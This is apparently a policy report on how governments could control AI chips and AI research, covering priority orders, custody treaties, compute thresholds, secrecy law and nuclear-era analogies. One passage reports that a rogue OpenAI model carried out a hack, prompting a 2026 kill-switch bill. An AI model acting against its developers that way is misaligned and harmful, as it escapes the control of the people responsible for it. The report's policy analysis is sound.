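A government can obtain chips in an emergency without owning a factory. Under the US Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to fill defence orders ahead of all others. Officials rate these orders DO or DX. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before unrated orders. A company that normally sells the product must usually accept a rated order, and it may not charge more than it would charge another customer. It must then pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so an order for a radar can also give priority to the chips, boards and packaging inside it. Anyone who wilfully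 disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

The Pentagon rates hundreds of thousands of orders a year. "National defence" in the Act includes energy, emergency response and critical infrastructure, so the president could probably justify rated orders for AI chips. He can also allocate materials, which means deciding who gets how much. To do this across the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption.

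These powers have two limits. First, they apply only to companies in the United States, and most AI chips come from Taiwan. Washington has agreements with several allies to put each other's defence orders first, but foreign companies take part voluntarily. Second, the government has to pay for what it orders. The 1950 Act originally let the president requisition property as well, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. In 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills, the Supreme Court ruled that a president can't take over an industry without authority from Congress.

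The European Chips Act of 2023 gives the EU a narrower power. If a serious chip shortage threatens essential sectors such as health, energy or defence, the EU's member governments can declare a crisis if the European Commission proposes it. The Commission may then require certain factories to put orders for those sectors first, at a fair price. This applies to plants with a special EU status and to companies that accepted the condition when they took public money. The EU did not declare a crisis when Nexperia's chips ran short in 2025. The power would do little for AI, because no European factory makes leading AI processors.

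### Are chips like uranium?

Governments own some shares in chip companies, hold some vetoes, and have a right to get their orders filled first. Whether they could own the whole supply, as the United States did with fissile material, depends partly on how similar chips are to uranium.

AI chips have fewer producers than uranium, which many countries have as ore. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run. A government that controlled those plants and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory would control nearly all new supply outside China. But the chip plants are mostly in Taiwan and belong to shareholders around the world, whereas the US government already owned the American atomic plants in 1946.

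Chips are easier to count than fissile material but harder to detect. Each chip can carry a serial number, whereas plutonium can get stuck in pipes, where it is hard to measure. Inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation and find traces of it on a wiped surface years later. Chips leave no such trace, so inspectors have to look for their electricity use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but sixteen H100s need only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

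Civilian uses are a bigger problem for a state owner. A government can hold back highly enriched uranium, but it could not hold back a dangerous grade of chip, because the same chips serve every purpose. Banks, hospitals and software companies rent AI chips by the hour, and a state owner would have to decide which of them got less.

AI chips go out of date within a few years, whereas plutonium made in the 1940s would still work in a bomb because it has a half-life of 24,000 years. Nvidia's B200 has more than twice the total processing performance of the H100, which is only about two years older. A state that bought every chip would therefore have to keep buying or watch its stock lose value. Rapid progress also helps a government that controls only new production, because older chips become a smaller share of the world's computing power. If that power doubled every year, the chips that existed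 at the start would make up an eighth of the total after three years. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, and even a small share of a huge stock can be enough to be dangerous.

Chips, unlike plutonium, can be used remotely, which makes state custody of them less disruptive than it sounds. A company could use chips in a government building much as it uses rented ones now, and the government could cut off its access immediately. But the government wouldn't know from custody alone who was using the chips or for what. The reactor fuel leased in the 1950s was simpler to monitor because it could only be used where it was.

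Chips differ most from plutonium in how the amount needed for a dangerous project changes over time. Better design has reduced the plutonium needed for a bomb, but physics sets a rough lower limit. Training an AI model to a given level of ability takes about a third as much computation each year as the year before, on the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The trend is uncertain, and the study behind it puts the halving time at 5 to 14 months. Even at 14 months, in under five years one chip could train a model that takes 16 today.

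A government could control AI chip production more easily than it ever controlled uranium mining, but the quantity of chips it had to control would keep shrinking.

### What would a full takeover cost?

Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest owners of AI chips, all American companies, held nearly 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Buying these at 2025 prices of about $31,000 per H100 would cost roughly $330 billion. The hardware might cost less than that, because newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power. This estimate excludes buildings, power equipment and lost business.

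The Fifth Amendment lets the US government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Five companies own most of the world's AI chips, so with an act of Congress and enough money, the government could take at least the ones inside the country. It would still not control the factories in Taiwan or China's own chips. The obstacle is political as much as practical, and few people who want strict control of chips propose state ownership.

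### The proposal for monitored custody

The fullest plan, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025, leaves chips with their owners but restricts where they may be. The United States and China would lead a coalition formed mainly to prevent artificial superintelligence. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it in a facility declared to the coalition. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller groups might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

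The plan counts chips as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or work on a task together. It also sets a memory limit equal to the memory of 16 H100s. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 system exceeds the threshold. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had seen it destroyed.

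New chips would be monitored from the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, through packaging, testing and assembly, until they reached a declared facility. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve every sale of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because chips wear out in a few years, while a factory can keep making them after its country leaves the agreement. The coalition could also limit how many AI chips are made each year.

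Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could not easily join because few countries recognise it as a state. The plan suggests an arrangement like the one with the United States that already lets international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites.

Inspectors would check what the chips were doing as well as where they were. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work an operator had declared. If they couldn't rule out forbidden training, they could order the chips switched off. Scher and colleagues regard physical custody as a substitute for better hardware. They cite an estimate that chips able to report their own use reliably, even to a suspicious foreign government, are two to five years away.

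### Why 16 chips?

The plan bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The 16-chip limit is meant to make such a run too slow on unmonitored chips. In real training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of their full sixteen-bit speed, 16 H100s manage:

*16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second*

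Dividing 10^24 by this speed gives 158 million seconds, or five years. Scher and colleagues instead assume that the developer uses eight-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, and reaches 50% of full speed. Under those assumptions, the time falls to two years.

| Unmonitored chips | 16-bit, 40% of full speed | 8-bit, 50% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 2 years |
| 750 H100s | 39 days | 16 days |

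The second row is close to the US licensing threshold for remote access, about 758 H100s. A Chinese company that rented just under that number could finish a treaty-banned run in weeks. The US rule was not meant to stop runs of this size.

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, asked companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The proposed treaty would set a threshold over 6,000 times lower.

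The threshold looks reasonable for law-abiding owners, since few private individuals own that many AI chips, but it is less secure against deliberate cheating. A government could place 47 groups of 16 chips in different buildings and link them over ordinary connections. The plan forbids this, and the slow links would leave the chips idle much of the time, but inspectors would have to find sites that each use no more electricity than a small workshop. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcement at this level would be hard and that the limit might have to fall to eight chips. Their plan relies on sales records, informants and surprise inspections.

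### Tracking chips without taking them in

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes less intrusive controls, which it calls "compute security". It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They compare chips to uranium. Under their proposal, a government would know where high-end chips are, watch shipments, check inventories and confirm that old chips had been scrapped. A software update could make chips report their location.

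The two plans differ mostly in whom they are meant to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They expect the great powers to keep building advanced AI and to restrain one another through the threat of sabotage, including cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues want to stop everyone, including the United States and China, so each government needs proof of what the other's chips are doing.

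Tracking chips costs much less than checking how they are used, and it needs no foreign inspectors in American data centres. Governments could begin under present export law by attaching conditions to licences. Tracking may be enough to keep chips from a terrorist group, since a group that can't buy several hundred chips can't train a large model, although it could still copy one. It would do little to restrain a state that trains models openly in its own data centres, so limiting what great powers build requires some check on how they use their chips.

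### Objections to custody

The plan would be costly, mainly because it would mean giving up better models and would lower the value of data centres built to train them. Monitoring itself seems affordable compared with the price of a data centre, and Scher and colleagues argue that it would barely affect other chips because large memory stacks make AI processors easy to recognise. They concede that their plan would forgo useful AI and hurt industry and financial markets, but think that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies this. Someone who puts the risk far lower would reasonably find these losses too great, and the design of the chip controls can't settle that disagreement.

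Critics could also object that custody would give governments too much power. The plan allows for chips that the coalition can switch off remotely, and officials would approve the larger training runs. A government could use these powers against a company or newspaper it disliked. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course may leave a superintelligent AI in the hands of one to ten people, which they consider a worse concentration of power. They suggest narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards, and each leading country could veto the technical body's decisions. The vetoes would protect the United States and China from each other but would do less for a company that its own government wanted to pressure. The Intel documents suggest that this is a realistic worry even when the government's formal powers are small.

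If one country acted alone, its industry might leave. This concern has already come up over the November rule on remote access. World Journal's *Nvidia終止對中銷售H200 川普政府25%晶片抽成沒了* quotes export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens, who thinks data centres unable to prove they have no Chinese customers may turn to other companies' chips. It also cites the investment bank Jefferies' estimate that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, though Nvidia expects other customers to make up for this. Nexperia's Chinese unit went further and set up its own supply chain.

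Under the treaty, members could not normally sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, so a company that left would have few places to go. This restriction would work well as long as both the United States and China belong, but it would largely fail without China, which is building a complete supply chain of its own and would have strong reason to welcome customers.

A final difficulty is that monitored chips still work, so a government that expelled the inspectors could begin a huge training run the same day. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against proposing this, to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on other countries to react in time. Nuclear inspectors use "significant quantities" in the similar hope that an alarm will come early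 enough for somebody to act. A state with plutonium still has to make it into a weapon, though, while a data centre full of AI chips is ready to use.

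## Could chip and AI research be made secret under present law?

A limit on chips weakens as researchers find ways to train the same model with fewer of them, so a government that wants a lasting limit may also have to restrict research. Companies already keep some of this research secret from competitors, and several governments punish people who take chip knowledge abroad. But the United States has no general law that makes private AI research secret the way the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research.

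### Existing limits on chip knowledge

Companies keep most chip knowledge secret by choice. US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. Stealing one can bring up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking files on the company's AI chips and data centres while he pursued business in China. But trade secret law protects the owner's interests, so it doesn't stop Google from publishing the same files or a rival from working out their contents independently.

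Deemed-export licensing protects the state's interest by limiting what a US chipmaker may show its foreign employees. The 2022 chip rules went further by requiring US citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. Neither rule makes the knowledge secret in general, because export rules mostly don't cover published information. A company that isn't allowed to show a process to a Chinese engineer can usually still publish it.

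Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish economic espionage involving "national core key technologies". The first list of these technologies, from December 2023, had 22 entries, including the manufacture of chips at 14 nanometres and below. Leaking a listed trade secret to a foreign power can bring five to twelve years in prison. People who work on listed technologies with substantial government funding also need permission to travel to China. In August 2025 prosecutors used the law against former TSMC employees accused of copying details of the company's two-nanometre process. The alleged recipient worked for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, so the law can also apply to leaks to friendly countries.

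South Korea keeps a similar list of "national core technologies", which includes advanced memory chips. A company that developed a listed technology with state money needs government approval to export it. Other companies must notify the government, which can block the export. Leaking a listed technology abroad carries at least three years in prison. Even so, prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that a former Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of production steps by hand, which no computer security system would have detected, before joining the Chinese memory maker CXMT.

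Japan began keeping some patent applications secret in May 2024. Officials screen applications in 25 fields. The list of fields is public, unlike the American screening list, and covers mainly weapons, space and nuclear technology, so most chipmaking inventions fall outside it. If officials order secrecy, the inventor may not disclose the invention but can claim compensation.

China requires licences to export the technologies in an official catalogue, which has included some recommendation algorithms since 2020. In January 2026 its commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with these rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Yet Chinese companies still publish papers and whole models,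 so the government evidently doesn't want to keep all AI research within China.

These rules mostly stop people from passing on secrets their employer already wants to keep. A general secrecy law would also have to stop the employer, or a university, from publishing its own work.

### The control on model weights

The United States briefly planned to control finished AI models as well as chips. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. BIS created an export control on weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. King & Spalding, a law firm, notes that it excluded models whose developers publish the weights, and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. On 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full sixteen-bit speed, a run of that size takes nearly ten months:

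*10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds*

A second rule extended the control to weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. The control as a whole could do little to stop knowledge from spreading, because a developer could escape it by releasing the model publicly.

BIS had never enforced either part, and the November 2026 rule formally removed both, as Holland & Knight explain. The United States now restricts the chips that run the most capable models but has no general export control on the models' weights.

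The government can still act against a single model. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes export controls that forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public access. Members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis was, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Officials had earlier dropped secrecy orders and encryption rules in much the same way, which ended the disputes without settling whether they had the power to impose them.

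### The test for stopping a publication

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the lawsuits that would probably follow if the US government declared certain methods of training AI secret, including those that companies had discovered with their own money. Scher also co-wrote the treaty proposal described in the last section. Mark and Scher think such secrecy is sound policy, but they consider the legal basis for it unsteady.

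Classifying a document doesn't by itself stop a newspaper from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers, a Defense Department study of the Vietnam War, were classified when the *New York Times* obtained them in 1971, but the government still had to ask the courts to stop publication. The Supreme Court refused. Mark and Scher take their test for prior restraint from that case, which requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

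Those words come from a concurring opinion that only two justices signed, so they bind lower courts less firmly than Mark and Scher imply. The Court's short opinion still put a heavy burden on the government. The judge who stopped the hydrogen bomb article in 1979 found that the case met the two justices' test.

Most AI research would have trouble meeting this test. A paper on cheaper training does no damage until somebody with many chips uses the method to build a model and then misuses or loses control of it. That makes the harm indirect and probably slow. Experts also disagree about how likely it is. The government could most easily prove that the harm is irreparable, since nobody can take back a published paper. A paper with tested instructions for making an existing model design a pandemic virus would come much closer to meeting the whole test.

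Mark and Scher point out that the government could prove what nuclear weapons do, but in 2025 had no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. It now has somewhat better evidence. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a hack by a rogue OpenAI model led to a bill in July 2026 that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The incident would help persuade a court that AI can do harm nobody ordered, but it would not show how much one more research paper would add to the danger.

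The government could instead prosecute people after they publish. It has rarely done so for nuclear secrets, partly because a public trial may confirm or reveal the information. Agencies often prefer to discipline the leaker quietly, but they can do this only to people they employ or have cleared. Clearances and prison terms also do not stop every leak. In 2023, secret American assessments of the war in Ukraine appeared in online chat rooms, and Jack Teixeira, an airman with access to them, later pleaded guilty.

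### Papers, code and weights

The First Amendment gives less protection to things that work like machines than to things that explain ideas. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect some products of AI research less than others, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on any of them.

| What the government restricts | Likely protection as speech | What the government would probably have to show |
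|---|---|---|
| Academic paper | Strong | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| Company's research paper | Probably somewhat weaker | Probably the same |
| Source code for training | Some, because people read and discuss it | An important public interest, if the rule targets what the code does |
| Model weights | Probably none | A legitimate reason |
| Public release of a model | Uncertain | A fair licensing procedure and an important or compelling interest |

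Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs directly, because nobody can read a trillion weights and learn from them as an engineer can from a training program. They think the appeal panel in Bernstein's encryption case left object code unprotected. The ruling is weak support for their view, because the panel stressed how narrow it was and a larger panel later withdrew it. A university that publishes weights so that others can check its findings could reasonably claim to be communicating something.

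A licence requirement for releasing models would be easier to defend than a ban on papers. If a court treated a model as speech, the licensing office would have to set clear standards and decide quickly, applicants would need access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Courts have accepted limits on software that does something dangerous, such as files for printing guns. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and peaceful negotiation to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher therefore think a more distant danger, such as AI help in making biological weapons, might justify controls on releasing a model.

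On this reading, the government could more easily keep a finished model private than suppress the paper explaining how to build it. Keeping the model private would help more against a terrorist group than against a rival state with its own data centres, which could make more use of the paper.

### Who has the authority?

No US agency can currently order private AI researchers to keep their work secret, so a president who wanted this would have to find the power in an existing law or ask Congress for a new one.

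Recent Supreme Court decisions have made the first route harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI is a major question, since private investment in it passed $100 billion in 2024. According to WilmerHale, even the new BIS rule on rented chips appears to expand the agency's authority. An attempt to classify research that never leaves the country would have a much weaker legal basis.

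The president could quickly use the Defense Production Act instead, but Congress wrote it to help the government obtain goods, whereas secrecy means stopping a company from supplying something. The Act's rules on scarce materials might fit advanced chips, but they fit model weights poorly because a file that anyone can copy is not scarce. President Biden based his 2023 reporting order on the Act, and nobody challenged this in court while the order lasted. Mark and Scher still consider the Act too risky a basis for secrecy, because a power to collect information from developers doesn't include a power to silence them.

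Emergency powers have similar gaps. The main law that lets a president restrict foreign dealings during a declared emergency exempts most publications and other "informational materials". In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this law did not authorise tariffs, so the current Court is unlikely to decide that it gives the president power over domestic research.

If Congress created a new agency, ordinary procedure would slow it down. A White House office can take 90 days to review a draft rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take another 90 days to review the final version. With a 60-day comment period, these steps can take 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would fall by about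 half in those 240 days.

Asking ten or more companies the same questions requires a separate approval. Mark and Scher say this approval can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days when the final White House review is included.

Delay is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, because Congress can waive the procedures. Agencies can also skip public comment for military and foreign affairs matters, or for "good cause". A 2012 government survey found that agencies had issued about a third of rules without advance notice. But the export law that let BIS issue its November rule so quickly applies to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and gives the government no general power to stop one American from telling another how to train a model.

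### What has changed since 2021?

Fischer and colleagues judged in 2021 that a born-secret law for AI was "very unlikely" unless security concerns rose substantially. The born-secret law for nuclear research covered a field that the government paid for and already kept secret, whereas companies fund most leading AI research, and industry does 96% of American chip research. AI researchers were also used to publishing openly. Chip designers would find it very costly to hide their work from foreigners, because foreign factories make their chips with foreign machines. Fischer and colleagues also expected lawsuits and thought some companies might leave the country.

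Security concerns have risen a great deal since then. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The review is formally voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting system de facto licensing. The system's framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Researchers who object to a secret standard have less to challenge in court, because there is no public text and companies have formally agreed to take part.

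Leading American AI companies have also become more guarded about their research. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. A secrecy law would therefore disrupt these companies less than it would have in 2021, and might even suit them if it also stopped their rivals from publishing. University researchers and companies that release their models openly would lose much more.

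Congress may also be more willing to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Democrats won both houses, and members of both parties want tighter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill. But the measures under discussion mostly concern models, companies and chips rather than research. Private funding, the foreign supply chain and the First Amendment are still obstacles to a secrecy law for research. Fischer and colleagues' judgement therefore still looks right for a law as broad as the nuclear one. A narrower law, covering the weights of the most capable models or a short list of dangerous methods, seems much more plausible than it did in 2021.

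### A treaty to stop the research

Scher and colleagues want to go beyond secrecy. Under Article VIII of their draft treaty, countries would stop certain research altogether, since a method discovered in secret can still make AI more powerful. The article restricts work in four areas:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, or methods that need far less computing power
- ways of spreading training over many sites, or of evading the treaty's limits on computation
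- advances in making AI chips or their components
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

It exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis.

A new international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted work into two classes. Researchers could continue *controlled* research if their government monitored it and made it available to the division. They could not do *prohibited* research, and member countries would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching, publishing or hosting it. The draft leaves the division to assign topics to each class, and the division could move the boundary as the technology changed.

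Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because better methods steadily weaken a cap on computation, and progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. A new kind of method might need so little computation that controls on AI chips would be useless.

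They restrict chip research for a different reason. A chip that is twice as energy-efficient would let a hidden data centre do the same work with half the power, making it harder to find. A simpler way to make AI chips could also let a country build them outside the few factories that inspectors would watch. Factories could still make existing designs.

The ban on better chip manufacturing would be harder to keep narrow than the ban on better AI chip design. AI chips are easy to recognise, but phone and laptop processors depend on much the same advances in lithography and transistors. The ban could therefore slow most of the advanced chip industry. Countries could in principle allow these advances in other processors and forbid them only in AI chips, but any country that left the treaty would then have the better manufacturing process ready to use.

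In the United States, the treaty would also face First Amendment challenges. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty can't override constitutional rights, so Congress would still need a law that the courts would uphold. Stopping experiments is easier to defend than stopping publication, because running a training program is mainly conduct rather than speech. The clauses on teaching and publishing would face the test from the Pentagon Papers case. If an international office could change what was banned, researchers could also object that they couldn't know in advance what the law forbade.

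### Could inspectors tell?

Article IX sets out how countries would check on one another's researchers. Each would create an agency to keep in touch with people working near the restricted research areas and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Member countries would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

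The work involved depends on how many people inspectors need to watch. Scher and colleagues give rough numbers:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Researchers at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

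Officials could interview 5,000 researchers every year. But if they wrongly suspected 1% of honest people, they would raise 50 false alarms in that group and 700 among the conference-goers. The treaty allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, and its executive council must approve each one by consensus. The United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own site. Each would then depend on its intelligence services and on the other side's fear of being caught.

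Monitoring chips would help to expose forbidden research only if the research needed many of them. The treaty requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 operations. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 reported that their largest model took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, more than 400 times below that limit. Sixteen H100s, the number the treaty lets people keep outside monitored sites, could repeat the run in about an hour:

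*2.3 × 10^19 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15 a second) ≈ 3,650 seconds*

The researchers ran many other experiments before they arrived at that model, and ideas that work on a small scale often fail on a large one. Still, a few people in an ordinary office could plausibly make the kind of discovery Scher and colleagues fear most. They concede that small teams working on unusual methods might escape notice. If such a team needed a big training run to exploit its discovery, inspectors could still catch the team at the data centre, where they would check that operators used only approved methods.

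Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large efforts, but the Soviet biological weapons programme gives some reason for doubt. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. An AI treaty with interviews and auditors should do better, because the 1972 treaty had no inspectors, but the case shows that a closed state can hide a great deal when its scientists have nowhere safe to report.

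Chip manufacturing research is easier to monitor than AI methods because it needs clean rooms, rare machines and hundreds of suppliers. A new AI chip design is only a set of files until a factory makes it, and inspectors at the factory could test the product. Detection can still take years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine early that year, and that it nearly filled a factory floor. Some of the engineers had formerly worked for ASML, and some had used false names. The machine had not yet made a working chip, so a treaty body that learned of it then would still have had time to respond.

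Better technology might make some of this checking less intrusive. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to speed up work on tools that would let countries verify AI agreements without trusting each other. They are unsure whether slowing AI research would do more good than harm. If slowing it became necessary, they would favor danger thresholds set in advance and incentives for companies to move staff and computing power away from the riskiest work. A company that accepts such an offer has little reason to go to court, but the government would still need to confirm that the company's researchers had changed jobs.

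## Does the case for secrecy hold?

A government that found a lawful way to make research secret would still need a good reason to do it. People who favour secrecy argue that it delays a rival state, keeps dangerous methods from small groups, stops better algorithms from undermining controls on chips, and allows time to make a technology safe. All four arguments depend on how long a secret lasts, and the atomic bomb provides the best-documented evidence on that.

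### Delaying a rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for hiding AI research from China in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will decide military competition between states, so a lead in it is very valuable.
2. The American lead rests partly on methods that China doesn't know.
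3. China would need a long time to find these methods on its own.
4. Good security can stop China from stealing them.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) makes a similar argument and warns that China could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power" if it developed such AI first. Someone can accept the first two premises and still doubt the third and fourth.

On the third, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) traces how each of the five powers that tried to build a bomb got its main ideas. Before physicists knew about fission, only Leo Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. After the news of fission in January 1939, Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week. Szilard had meant to ask Fermi and Joliot to keep quiet, but he was ill with a cold.

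Other ideas spread much more slowly:

| Idea | Who had it first | How others got it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction from fission | Szilard, January 1939 | Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer, independently, within about a week |
| Plutonium bomb | United States, May 1940 | Germany, independently, July 1940; Britain, early 1941; Soviet Union, by spying, 1943 |
| Reactor with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice | United States, July 1939 | Soviet Union, after a hint from spies, 1943; Germany, February 1945 |
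| Uranium bomb using fast neutrons | Britain, February 1940 | Soviet Union, independently; United States, from Britain, 1941; Germany, probably never |

The German physicists matched the American idea for a plutonium bomb in two months but took more than five years to try a lattice. The Soviet team ruled out reactors that ran on natural uranium, but after spies reported that the Americans and British were working on them, it found the lattice almost at once. Ord therefore counts the mere fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets, though no country could keep that fact secret after using a bomb.

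Katja Grace's study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), found that his campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. His secret patent of 1934 neither hid the idea of a chain reaction nor interested the British military in it.

### What spies took

Evidence from the 1940s counts against the fourth premise. In 1944 the head of the Soviet bomb programme noted that his latest batch of stolen documents ran to about 3,000 pages. A summary of Britain's main report on the bomb had reached Moscow in September 1941, two months after British scientists finished the report. Ord estimates that key ideas from the American and British programmes leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough.

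Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. If so, perfect security would have extended the American lead from four years to five or six, a real gain but not a lasting monopoly. The Soviet Union also tested a hydrogen bomb about three years after the United States did, or within one year if its partly thermonuclear test of 1953 counts.

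Ord concedes that only the Soviet Union spied this well, helped by Western communists who often refused payment. He still guesses that spying will keep working. He suggests that a belief in open technology could lead today's insiders to leak, as communism led some physicists to do.

Secrets seem easier to steal from today's AI companies than they were from Los Alamos. War on the Rocks, citing an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, likens the companies' security to Swiss cheese. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* why methods are harder to guard than model weights. The weights are a file, but an insight is also found in code, messages, experiments and people's memories, and an employee can reveal some insights in a short conversation. They still think companies can cut the risk substantially. Their RAND report lists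 44 routes of attack and sets out five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Many leading companies may already follow the practices at the lower levels. The higher levels have to stop foreign intelligence services, and nobody outside the companies can yet say whether they would.

### A simple model of a lead

Better security is worth most when rivals are unlikely to discover the secret on their own. A simple model, with rates invented for illustration, shows how much this matters.

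Suppose that rivals rediscover a secret at a rate of *r* per year and that it leaks to them at a rate of *l* per year. If both rates are steady and independent of each other, the holder's average lead is:

*lead = 1 ÷ (r + l) years*

The same reasoning applies to dice. A six has a one-in-six chance on each throw, so it takes six throws on average to get one.

| Kind of secret | *r* | *l* | Average lead | Lead if nothing leaks |
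|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to rediscover | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 years | 0.5 years |
| Hard to rediscover | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 years | 10 years |

Perfect security adds about five weeks of secrecy when the secret is easy to find and more than eight years when it is hard. The number of rivals also matters, because their rates of discovery add up. Ten laboratories that would each need five years on average to find a method have a combined *r* of 2, so one of them will probably find it within months, and everyone will have it if that laboratory publishes.

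In practice, the rates of discovery and leaks vary over time. A rival makes discoveries faster once it learns of a product that proves the method works, as Soviet physicists did when they heard about natural-uranium reactors. Leaks also come in batches, because a single spy can steal dozens of secrets at once.

### How fast do rivals catch up in AI?

AI algorithms look more like the easy case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid both the training method and the reasoning. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later and published its method. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes this as a general pattern, in which researchers reproduce breakthroughs with little information about how they work.

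The overall gap between American and Chinese models is also short. Mahmood told a House committee that it was about seven months, the same as Epoch AI's average. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said in June 2026 that it was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Stanford's AI Index suggests that it has almost disappeared. Others reply that good benchmark scores don't show that China has the computing power to compete at the frontier.

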